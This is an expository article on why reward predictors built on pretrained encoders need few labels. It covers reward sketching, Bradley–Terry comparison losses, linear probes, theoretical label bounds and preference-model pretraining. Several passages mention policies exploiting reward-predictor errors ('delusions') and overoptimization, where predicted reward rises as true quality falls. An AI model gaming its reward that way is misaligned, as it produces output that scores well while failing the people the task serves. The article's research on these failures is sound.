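# Pretrained representations as the source of label efficiency in reward prediction

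## Reward predictors, pretrained encoders and label budgets

A reward predictor, or reward model, is a learned function that scores something an agent has done. It may score a single camera frame from a robot, a whole attempt at a task (an episode), or a chatbot's written answer. Reinforcement learning trains an agent's decision rule, its policy, to collect as much reward as possible, which takes a very large number of scores. A video game's rules provide these scores, but no formula does so for lifting a crumpled cloth or explaining a physics problem well. For such tasks, people or expensive automated judges have to provide judgments, and the predictor learns from those judgments to score far more behavior than anyone could review.

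Developers now often build reward predictors on top of a language, vision or video model pretrained on other data. A popular explanation for why these predictors need few labels is that the pretrained network already represents the difference between a finished and an unfinished task, so the labels are needed only to identify that difference. Whether this explanation holds depends on which parts of the predictor are trained on the labels and on what counts as a label in a given study.

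### Stretching a few judgments over many episodes

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score directly. They had contractors compare pairs of short video clips while a neural network fitted a reward function to the answers and the agent trained on that function's output. They used 700 human comparisons on simulated robot tasks, and across their experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

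*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of the same idea applied to stored robot data. The researchers kept everything their robot arm had done in one archive, including clumsy attempts, random movement and work on unrelated tasks. For a new task, a person first steered the robot through some demonstrations. Annotators then watched a subset of the archived episodes and drew a curve of progress over time for each one, called a "reward sketch", which gave every frame a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a network on the sketches to score frames, ran it over the whole archive, and trained a policy on the scored episodes without moving the robot.

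Annotators sketched rewards for 894 episodes of lifting a green object, 1,201 of stacking it on a red one and 585 of lifting a cloth. Each policy learned from a dataset of roughly 37,000 episodes, so the sketches covered between 1.6% and 3.2% of the data. In tests with familiar objects, the lifting policy succeeded in 80% of trials and the stacking policy in 60%. When Cabi and colleagues kept the reward function but trained each policy only on episodes of its own task, both rates fell to zero. Most of the reward function's value therefore came from scoring episodes that were not collected for the task.

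In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) tested how few labels a reward predictor needs. They used a simulated arm, with about 8,000 episodes per task, and generated labels from the simulator's true reward, so annotator error played no part. When only 16 to 47 episodes had success marked at each step, a predictor trained on those alone gave erratic results. Adding the unlabeled episodes to its training set, with every frame treated as a failure, brought the policies close to those trained on the true reward. This works because most unlabeled frames really are failures. Training on labeled episodes alone seldom matched this, even with eight times as many labels.

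Both robot projects learned from raw pixels, and neither pretrained the reward network on outside data. The simulated study saved labels by using unlabeled episodes of the same robot in the same scene. A predictor can therefore be label-efficient without pretraining, and a fair test of the pretraining explanation has to hold the use of such episodes constant.

### Encoder, features and head

A pretrained predictor has two parts. The encoder, or backbone, is the network that turns an input into a vector of numbers; those numbers are the features, also called the representation. The head turns the features into a score. The simplest head is linear: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results,

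$$s = w^\top h + b,$$

where $h$ is the feature vector, $w$ the weights and $b$ an optional constant. Researchers who leave the encoder's weights alone and fit only the head speak of frozen features. They call the head a probe when they want to find out what information the features hold, although many papers use "probe" for any small model on frozen features, including one that later serves as a reward. Full fine-tuning trains all the encoder's weights together with the head.

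A reward head can be about a million times smaller than the pretrained model it is built on. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes images and text, with 2 billion weights. They averaged its activations over the words of a response, at a layer somewhat below the top, to get a vector of 2,048 numbers. Their head has no constant term, so it has 2,048 trainable weights. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) puts a linear head with a constant term on a language model of similar size, for 2,049 trainable weights. The comparison methods in that paper update the policy with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to fixed weights. Even when restricted to the last layer, these methods train 102,400 weights.

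A small head may still need many labels. With 500 labels, many settings of 2,048 weights fit equally well, and the choice among them determines how the predictor treats new cases. Training the small head only reweights the features the encoder already provides, so it cannot add a distinction the encoder lacks.

A reward predictor can keep its pretrained model frozen, or it can start from the pretrained weights and continue training the whole network. *World-Env (2025)* keeps an existing vision-language model frozen, and a small head turns the model's output on robot video into a probability that the robot has completed the task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, pretrained an encoder on reward-free recordings from the same environment, then used it to initialize a reward model that they trained further. Their agents learned image-based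 manipulation tasks faster than with random initialization. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first trained a language model to rank items from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and only then fine-tuned it on the real labels, using as few as 500 pairs.

The last route involves no fitting. A researcher describes the standard in words and prompts the pretrained model for a verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used either the model's written verdict or the difference between the log-probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No". They also fitted probes to the same models, so theirs is one of the cleaner comparisons between routes.

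If a linear head on a frozen encoder predicts reward well, the encoder already represented the necessary information before any labels were used. Success after full fine-tuning is weaker evidence of this, because the labels may have changed the features. Measuring how much the starting point contributed requires a comparison with random initialization or a different encoder.

### Two training losses

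When each label marks one item as a success or a failure, the usual choice is the logistic loss. The score passes through the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which squeezes it into a probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and the loss for a label $y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) is

$$-\,y \log p \;-\; (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

An episode with a score of 1.2 gets a success probability of 0.77. The loss is 0.26 if the episode succeeded and 1.46 if it failed. Xie and colleagues trained their probes this way, and Konyushkova and colleagues did the same for individual frames.

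Comparisons call for a different loss, and there are good reasons to collect comparisons. The annotators who drew reward sketches for Cabi and colleagues agreed on which of two moments in an episode was better but used inconsistent scales, so the researchers trained their network mainly on order within an episode. The standard tool for such data is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers item A to item B at

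$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}} = \sigma(s_A - s_B),$$

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made.

Suppose a reward predictor gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is $\sigma(1.0) = 1/(1+0.368) = 0.73$. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the annotator chose A and $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if the annotator chose B. If the annotator chose A, a training step raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27, the gap between the prediction and certainty. For a linear head on frozen features, this step moves the weights along $h_A - h_B$, the difference between the two feature vectors. If the encoder gives A and B the same vector, the label doesn't change the weights. Pretraining therefore matters because the encoder determines the directions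 in which a label can move the weights.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would have produced the same probability and the same loss. Because the absolute level is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to zero mean and constant spread before training a policy on them. Li, Fan and colleagues note that the offset may also differ between prompts, so a score of 0.8 on one question can't be compared with a 0.8 on another. A predictor trained only on pairs can rank two attempts at a task without indicating whether either succeeded.

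Christiano and colleagues compared video clips by summing the predicted reward over all the steps of each clip, so each answer from a contractor applied to one to two seconds of behavior. They also assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random, which stops a single careless answer from dominating the fit.

The Bradley–Terry setup scores each item separately and combines the scores only in the loss. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots built on a vision-language model, instead processes both videos together so that the network's pretrained attention can relate moments in one to moments in the other. This raised the measure of trajectory ranking on held-out robot data from 0.325 to 0.655. The same pretrained network can thus yield quite different accuracy depending on whether the loss lets it use its pretrained attention to compare the items.

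### What counts as one label

Papers on label efficiency use the word "label" for things that differ in cost and in information by orders of magnitude.

| Study | One label is | Number used for training | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabi and colleagues | a progress curve over one episode | about 90% of 585 to 1,201 per task | human annotators |
| Konyushkova and colleagues, coarse | a success mark for one episode | 181 to 371 per task | simulator's true reward |
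| Konyushkova and colleagues, fine | a success mark for each step | every step in 16 to 47 episodes per task | simulator's true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | a choice between two short clips | 700 in the simulated robot runs | contractors |
| Xie and colleagues | whether one answer meets one criterion | 3,766, from 500 answers (some held back for tuning) | GPT-4o |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | a real caption ranked above an altered copy | 15,000 or 60,000 pairs | a text-editing program |

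A label budget can look a hundred times larger or smaller depending on the unit counted. Cabi and colleagues collected 894 sketches of episodes lasting up to 200 steps, which gives up to about 179,000 scored frames, though neighboring frames look alike and so provide far less information than the same number of separate judgments. Xie and colleagues report good accuracy from 100 training questions, but each question came with two answers and an average of 7.5 criteria, which makes about 1,500 labels. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, annotators give a separate preference for each quality they name, so one pair of videos produces several labels. Li, Fan and colleagues compare every good caption in a batch of eight pairs with every altered one, which yields 64 comparisons without additional human judgments.

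Headline label counts leave out some of the labels used. For the box task, Konyushkova and colleagues trained on step-by-step labels from 28 episodes, then annotated another 89 episodes to choose among the trained models. Li, Fan and colleagues used no human preference labels for training, but they chose which layer to read by its accuracy on a labeled benchmark, which they exclude from their evidence of transfer. Askell and colleagues used their 500 pairs after training on a large amount of public data that already encoded human preferences. These practices are legitimate, but "few-shot" describes only the last stage of such a pipeline.

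The source of labels matters as much as their number. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 in total for their GPT-4o labels, but a predictor fitted to those labels approximates GPT-4o's judgment rather than a person's. In an audit of 600 of these decisions, human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% by weight, and most disagreements were about soft qualities such as completeness and clarity. Results from two few-label studies are comparable only if both report what counts as one label, how many distinct episodes or prompts the labels cover, where the labels came from, and how many labels they used in earlier stages and for model selection.

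### Three ways to measure success

Researchers evaluate a reward predictor by its accuracy on held-out labels of the same kind it trained on, its accuracy after a shift in the data (new objects, a new subject, answers from a different model), or the quality of a policy trained on its scores. The first measure is the easiest to obtain and the most common.

A probe that is more accurate on held-out answers can work less well as a reward. Xie and colleagues put probes on models of several sizes and scored them by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally. On held-out science answers, the probe on an 8-billion-weight model reached 0.864 and the one on a 1.7-billion-weight model 0.835. But the policy trained with the smaller model's probe as its reward scored 0.643 on the science rubrics, while the policy trained with the larger model's probe scored 0.506. The score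 before training was 0.232. The researchers suspect that the probes on larger models gave nearly every answer an extreme score, which left the training algorithm little to distinguish good attempts from better ones. They tested a single policy model in a single setup, so the reversal may not be general. A small probe fitted to science criteria reached a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical criteria, compared with 0.782 for a probe fitted to medical criteria.

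Konyushkova and colleagues also found that their predictors' classification scores were only loosely related to the quality of the resulting policies. Predictors with very high scores reliably led to good policies, but some with poor scores were also good enough. Cabi and colleagues found that some predictors gave high reward to undesired behavior, which they called "delusions". Their policies exploited these errors, and people had to sketch rewards for those episodes and retrain, usually two or three times per task. A held-out set drawn from older behavior would contain few such cases, because they appear only once a policy is optimized against the predicted reward. If this optimization goes far enough, it becomes overoptimization, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

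Policy quality is what ultimately matters, but it is an imperfect measure of the reward predictor because it also depends on the learning algorithm. Konyushkova and colleagues gave the same learned reward to two offline learning algorithms. One, which stays close to the behavior in the stored data, still did well on all four tasks. The other failed to learn any useful policy, although it had made reasonable progress on two of the tasks with the true reward.

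## Theoretical accounts of why pretrained features need fewer labels

Statistical theory gives the rate at which a reward predictor's error shrinks with more labels. The proofs depend on assumptions about what the features already contain, and most doubts about the pretraining explanation concern these assumptions.

### Linear rewards on known features

If the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features that the encoder already computes, learning the reward means estimating $d$ weights, and the number of labels needed grows in proportion to $d$. For a given $d$, this number doesn't depend on the encoder's size. Encoders with 2 billion and 200 billion weights need about the same number of labels if their feature vectors are equally long and the reward is linear in both sets of features.

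Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved a result of this kind for comparisons. They treat the features as fixed, typically a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with some true weight vector $\theta^*$, and they estimate it with the vector $\hat\theta$ that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. After $n$ comparisons that between them vary along every feature direction, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

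$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (h_{A_i}-h_{B_i})(h_{A_i}-h_{B_i})^\top .$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $h_{A_i}-h_{B_i}$ is the difference between the feature vectors of the two items in pair $i$. The square of the left-hand side is the average squared error in the predicted score gap over the training pairs. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many comparisons to reach the same error.

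The factor $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest score the model allows. If that score is 1, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 26, and if it is 5, $1/\gamma^2$ is about 22,600. The guarantee weakens because annotators who almost always prefer one item reveal little about how much better it is. Because $1/\gamma^2$ is so sensitive to the largest score, the bound is useful for understanding how the number of labels needed grows with $d$, but of little use for setting a label budget.

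The formula also measures error only in directions in which the training pairs differ. For example, out of 1,000 pairs of answers, 990 might differ by one unit in correctness alone and 10 by one unit in politeness alone. An overall error of 0.1 on the formula's left-hand side would then allow an error of about 0.1 in the weight on correctness, but an error of 1.0 in the weight on politeness. Zhu and colleagues point out that one could fill such gaps by asking about new pairs whose feature difference the earlier pairs cover worst.

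Coverage matters even more once a policy optimizes the predicted reward. Zhu and colleagues assume that the comparisons vary enough in the direction of the best answers' average feature vector, measured from a reference point. The comparisons need not cover every bad answer equally well. Under this condition, a method that scores each answer at the lowest value consistent with the data falls short of the best policy by an amount of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

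The ordinary approach of picking the answer with the highest fitted score has no such guarantee. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers in which this policy has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. An answer that rarely appears in the comparisons has an unreliable score, and choosing the maximum favors answers whose scores are too high. Zhu and colleagues connect this failure to overoptimization. A few labels may thus be enough to rank typical answers but too few to support a policy that searches for the best one.

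### When only a few features matter

A reward may depend on only a few of the encoder's features. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyzes comparisons in which at most $k$ of the $d$ true weights differ from zero. With $n$ comparisons, the best achievable squared error then falls from order $d/n$ to order $(k/n)\log(d/k)$. The logarithmic factor arises because the relevant features are not known in advance.

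They proved the upper limit for an estimator that searches over all sets of $k$ features, which takes too much computation for large $d$. A practical alternative adds an $\ell_1$ penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. It achieves order $(k/n)\log d$ if small groups of features are not too strongly correlated, and order $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$ without that condition. For a 2,048-number feature vector, 20 relevant features and 1,000 comparisons, the rates with natural logarithms are as follows.

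| Method | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fit all 2,048 weights | $d/n$ | 2.05 |
| Search over all sets of 20 features | $(k/n)\log(d/k)$ | 0.093 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, weakly correlated features | $(k/n)\log d$ | 0.15 |
| $\ell_1$ penalty, no condition on correlation | $\sqrt{(k/n)\log d}$ | 0.39 |

Fitting all the weights would take about 22,000 comparisons to reach the 0.093 that the subset search reaches with 1,000. These values leave out large constants, so they do not predict accuracy, though the ratio between the rows is informative. If feature differences and weight vectors have length at most 1, Yao and colleagues' constant for the subset search is about 1,280, which puts the guaranteed squared error above 100. The squared error can't exceed 4 in that setting, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee at 1,000 comparisons.

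The thousand pairs in the example can vary in at most 1,000 of the 2,048 directions. The lower bound that Yao and colleagues prove depends on that smaller number, which brings it to 0.065. Most of their bounds concern the pairs in the training set. Only the faster $\ell_1$ result also limits the error in the weights, which carries over to new pairs.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea on real preferences, using a frozen Llama-3.2-1B encoder with 2,048 features. The $\ell_1$ penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3% over an unpenalized head. On a public set of chatbot comparisons, the fitted head kept about 4.5% of the features (roughly 92) with 800 training pairs and about 7.5% (154) with 3,200. The shares were nearly the same on a second dataset, of Reddit answers. These results support the claim that a minority of features carries most of the usable signal, but they don't establish a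 fixed $k$. The number of features kept grew with the data, partly because the researchers reduced the penalty as $n$ rose.

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates the encoder uses for its features. Rotating the feature space leaves the $d/n$ rate unchanged, but it can turn a weight vector with 20 nonzero entries into one with 2,048. The linear argument does not require a pretrained network's coordinates to align with human preferences.

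Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, use a method that doesn't need this alignment. They subtract the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. They then fit linear rewards in the reduced space. They report that the linear reward model is competitive with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 reward model. The reduction needs no labels, since swapping the chosen and rejected answers flips the sign of a difference and leaves its direction of variation the same. Its weakness is that it may drop a direction that annotators care about because the differences vary little along it.

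### Features learned from other tasks

The linear argument assumes good features. Two theoretical papers from 2020 analyze a two-stage procedure that learns them from other tasks. The learner first uses plentiful data from many source tasks to fit one shared representation, with a separate head for each task. It then freezes the representation and fits a new head to a few labels from the target task.

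Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, gave a bound for regression with squared error. Let the raw input have $D$ numbers and the representation $d$ numbers, and let there be $T$ source tasks with $N$ examples each and $n$ labels for the target task. When the representation is a linear map, the error on the target task is of order

$$\frac{D\,d}{N\,T}+\frac{d}{n},$$

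compared with $D/n$ for learning the target task alone. With $D=10{,}000$, $d=20$, 100 source tasks of 100,000 examples and 1,000 target labels, each term comes to 0.02, for a total of 0.04. Without the source tasks the figure is 10. Additional target labels reduce only $d/n$, so however many of them there are, the total stays above the 0.02 that the source data leaves behind. Earlier bounds had improved only with the number of source tasks. In the bound by Du and colleagues, every source example helps.

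The result depends on three conditions. All tasks must share a true representation of the assumed kind. The source inputs must vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary, and the source part of the error is inversely proportional to how well they do so. The source heads must cover all $d$ directions of the representation fairly evenly. For example, if no source task depended on whether an answer is numerically correct, the representation could fit the source tasks well without keeping that information, and a reward based on numerical correctness would lose the benefit.

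Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extended the argument to nonlinear heads and more general losses. With $C(\mathcal H)$ for the complexity of the family of representations and $C(\mathcal F)$ for that of the heads, their bound, up to logarithmic factors, is

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H)+T\,C(\mathcal F)}{N\,T}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{n}}.$$

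The number $\nu$ measures how fully the source tasks cover the space of features. With ample source data, the number of labels needed depends only on the complexity of the head. When the source tasks are narrow, $\nu$ is small and the error from the representation grows. The Bradley–Terry loss meets the theorem's conditions on the loss function as long as scores stay within a fixed range. The theorem also requires every task to have the same input distribution, which is rarely true when moving from web text to chatbot answers.

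The proofs assume many separate tasks, but a language model learns from one, next-word prediction. Du and colleagues remark that their results carry over when the classes of a single classification problem replace the tasks. Next-word prediction is a classification problem in which each word is a class, with a linear layer at the end, so the analogy is reasonable. Their proofs don't cover it directly, though, because they use squared error and assume that the representation family contains the true representation.

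In the same paper, Du and colleagues show that a long feature vector can also save labels, provided that the source tasks depend mainly on a few directions. Fitting the source tasks with a penalty on large weights gives useful features a larger scale, so a head constrained to small weights relies mostly on those features. The label part of the error then depends on the largest variance of the inputs in any single direction, whereas for learning from scratch it depends on the sum of the variances over all directions. This analysis may describe modern encoders better than a count of 2,048 features.

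### Features learned without any labels

Encoders for text and video mostly learn by predicting parts of their input from other parts. Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, explained how such training can produce features suited to a task that nobody has labeled. Split each record into $X_1$ and $X_2$, and train a network to predict $X_2$ from $X_1$. Assume that the two parts are independent once the label $Y$ is known, so that $X_1$ carries information about $X_2$ only through $Y$. The best prediction is then a mixture of two averages,

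$$\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1]=p\,\mu_1+(1-p)\,\mu_0,$$

where $p$ is the probability of success given $X_1$, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average values of $X_2$ after success and failure.

Let $X_1$ be a camera image at the end of a robot's attempt and $X_2$ a force reading that averages 3 after success and 1 after failure. The prediction of $X_2$ from $X_1$ equals $1+2p$, where $p$ is the chance of success given the image, so a 90% chance gives a prediction of 2.8. A linear head recovers $p$ by subtracting 1 and halving. However large the image encoder is, the head has only two numbers to learn from labels, because the encoder has already learned to estimate $p$.

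Exact conditional independence rarely holds. Two camera views of the same attempt share the lighting and the object's color, so they remain dependent even when we know the attempt succeeded. Lee and colleagues handle such cases by adding hidden variables and allowing independence to be approximate. The representation must then capture the hidden variables too, which increases the number of labels needed, and any remaining dependence adds to the error.

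Tosh, Krishnamurthy and Hsu (2021), in *Contrastive Learning, Multi-View Redundancy, and Linear Models*, analyzed a different training task, in which a network learns to distinguish matching pairs of views from mismatched ones. Their main assumption is that the views are redundant, meaning that each view alone predicts the label almost as well as both together. Linear heads on the learned features are then close to optimal. To bound how long the feature vector must be, they also assume that the views are conditionally independent given a hidden variable.

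Redundancy is plausible for whether a text is friendly, since the first half of a friendly reply usually resembles the second. It is much less plausible for whether a proof is correct, because one bad step in the second half can make the proof wrong without changing anything in the first. The arguments from self-supervised learning therefore give more reason to expect label efficiency for qualities spread throughout an answer or a video than for qualities that depend on a single detail.

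### Two accounts of full fine-tuning

Counting the weights that full fine-tuning adjusts would suggest a need for billions of labels. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, argued that the relevant count is far smaller. They restricted training to a small random subspace around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$,

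$$\theta=\theta_0+Pz,$$

where $P$ is a fixed random projection and $z$ is a short vector, the only thing they trained. The intrinsic dimension is the length of $z$ at which the model reaches 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance. For the language model RoBERTa, 200 numbers were enough on a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger pretrained models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. The researchers derived a generalization bound that depends on this dimension and not on the number of weights.

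The 90% threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because always giving the more common answer on that paraphrase task is right about two-thirds of the time. The experiment still indicates that a pretrained network can reach a good solution by changing in many different directions, since a random 200-dimensional slice of its parameter space contained one.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when fine-tuning behaves like a linear fit. If the weights move only slightly, the network's output is approximately

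$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

One account approximates fine-tuning with a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to the pretrained weights. Training this model depends on the inputs only through the inner products of these gradients, which form a kernel, a table of how similar each pair of examples is. Kernels computed from pretrained models came close to fine-tuned performance on many of 14 text tasks with small training sets.

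If the kernel description is accurate, even full fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged. The labels only set coefficients on gradient features that pretraining has fixed, and the number of labels needed depends on how many directions of the kernel matter to the reward. If fine-tuning moves the network's weights far from their pretrained values, the kernel description fails and the linear bounds no longer apply. Fine-tuning may then improve the features or, as the feature-distortion theorem shows for one class of models, damage good ones. Both papers tested text classification, so their evidence about reward prediction is indirect.

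### The error that more labels cannot remove

The linear bounds assume that the features contain everything the reward depends on. A small example shows what happens when they don't. Each answer is either correct or incorrect and either clear or unclear, and all four combinations are equally common. The true score gives 2 points for correctness and 1 for clarity, and annotators always prefer the answer with the higher score. The encoder represents clarity but not correctness. Excluding pairs of identical answers, the possible comparisons fall into these groups.

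| How the two answers differ | Share of pairs | Verdict of a head that sees only clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Only in clarity | 2 in 6 | right |
| In both, and the correct answer is the clearer one | 1 in 6 | right |
| In both, and the correct answer is the less clear one | 1 in 6 | wrong |
| Only in correctness | 2 in 6 | coin flip |

The head reaches an accuracy of 67% (4 in 6), while a head with both features reaches 100%. The best weight on clarity is 1.10, which gives an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.606, against 0.693 for guessing. The expected loss is about 0.611 with 100 labels and 0.606 with 10,000, so labels after the first hundred barely reduce it. A label curve that flattens early can therefore mean that the task is easy or that the encoder lacks a feature, and only the level at which it flattens distinguishes the two.

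Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide this floor into two parts. They consider a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a model that knows the exact share of annotators who prefer each answer. One part, the embedding loss, arises because the encoder gives different answers the same vector. It accounts for all of the excess in the example above. The other part, the agreement cost, arises when no scalar score fits the pooled preferences. For example, if two-thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, no assignment of scores reproduces all three majorities.

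Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but expose more such cycles, which raises the agreement cost. In experiments with pretrained sentence encoders on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

Any score computed from coarse features can also be computed from finer ones that include them, so richer features can't by themselves raise the lowest achievable loss. A rise in loss at high dimension must therefore come from something else, such as restrictions on the fitted reward, limited data or incomplete fitting. In the three-way cycle, the excess loss is 0.057 per pair whether the encoder merges A and C or keeps all three apart. The decomposition assigns all of it to embedding loss in the first case and to agreement cost in the second. The decomposition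 is still useful in practice. A better encoder can remove embedding loss, but if the annotators' preferences form cycles, neither a better encoder nor more labels will help a predictor that gives each answer one score.

### Margin and connectivity in preference data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, studied which comparisons make a reward easy to learn. Their bound on ranking accuracy depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the true score gap between two answers, and a wider gap means it takes a larger estimation error to flip their order. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons constrain score differences on the test data. For a linear head on an encoder, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features, so researchers can compute this measure of coverage.

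To measure both on real data, they then trained linear heads on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets, and tested every head on the same UltraFeedback comparisons.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
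| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy varied by eight points across the rows, even though the encoder, the head and the number of labels were the same in each. The choice of pairs can thus greatly affect label efficiency even when pretraining is held constant. The results broadly match the theory, since SHP, which has high connectivity, beats two datasets with larger margins. The match isn't exact, because the head for PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than the one for HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. Four datasets are too few to show how connectivity and margin combine, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people. The bound also divides by connectivity, so values this small multiply its error term by between 660 and 11,800.

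Pukdee and colleagues also examined the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The model can represent preferences exactly if the preferred and rejected answers come from independent sources, but it may not if one answer is an edited version of the other, as with the altered captions that Li, Fan and colleagues paired with real ones. In a simulation with preferences that no Bradley–Terry model fits, the learned scores still converged on the closest such model. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 0.066, compared with 0.028 when the Bradley–Terry model was correct.

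A later paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), applies these quantities to how developers collect labels. It analyzes schemes that build comparisons around the best of $N$ candidate answers. Some of these schemes preserve the true ranking of answers. The paper examines how each scheme changes the margin and the connectivity, and therefore the number of comparisons needed.

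*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) enlarges a small set of labeled preference pairs by generating more pairs directly in the encoder's feature space. It proves that a reward model trained on the enlarged set can have a smaller estimation error than one trained on the original pairs, provided that the original set exceeds a certain size and that the error in reconstructing the features shrinks as that set grows. Estimation error is the part of the total error that labels can reduce. If the encoder gives a correct and an incorrect answer the same vector, pairs generated from those vectors also contain no information about correctness.

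## Label curves with and without extra pretraining

A label curve plots a reward predictor's accuracy against the number of labels it trained on. The cleanest test of whether pretraining explains label efficiency would compare two curves for the same network and labels, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights. For language, a much weaker encoder is often a more informative control, because a network with random weights would have to learn language from a few hundred comparisons and its accuracy would probably stay close to chance.

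Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran such a control for robot images, comparing a pretrained initialization with a random one. The main studies of extra pretraining for text reward models are by Askell and colleagues; Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*; and Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. All three start from a pretrained language model and measure what a further stage of training adds. Even the reward models that Fan and colleagues describe as trained "from scratch" begin with the pretrained weights of Llama-3.2-3B. The three studies therefore don't measure how many labels ordinary language pretraining saves, although a few of their results come close to it.

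*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives early figures for how many labels a pretrained model needs. The researchers trained GPT-2 with 5,000 human comparisons to continue text in a particular style, such as with positive sentiment, and with 60,000 to summarize. The summarization models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers rated these summaries highly, but the researchers suspected that they were relying on simple heuristics. Summarization used 12 times as many labels with the same pretraining, so it is hard to judge what pretraining contributed from a label count alone.

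### Preference-model pretraining

Askell and colleagues trained models in three stages. They first trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion weights to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in 400 billion tokens of text, mostly web pages and books. They then trained the models to rank pairs of texts from public websites, a stage called preference-model pretraining. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on a small set of comparisons for the task of interest. The control models skipped preference-model pretraining.

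| Source | Training pairs | Better text | Worse text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | an answer with a higher vote score | another answer to the same question |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | a thread ending in a comment with more upvotes | the same thread with a different last comment |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | a section after an editor removed suspected vandalism | the same section before the removal |

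The score of a Stack Exchange answer was $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, with an extra point if the asker accepted it. For example, an accepted answer with six upvotes scores 4, and an unaccepted answer with one upvote scores 1. Answers with five and six upvotes both score 3 before any extra point, so they could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them. The researchers also left out a Reddit forum on moral disputes because it overlapped with one of their test tasks.

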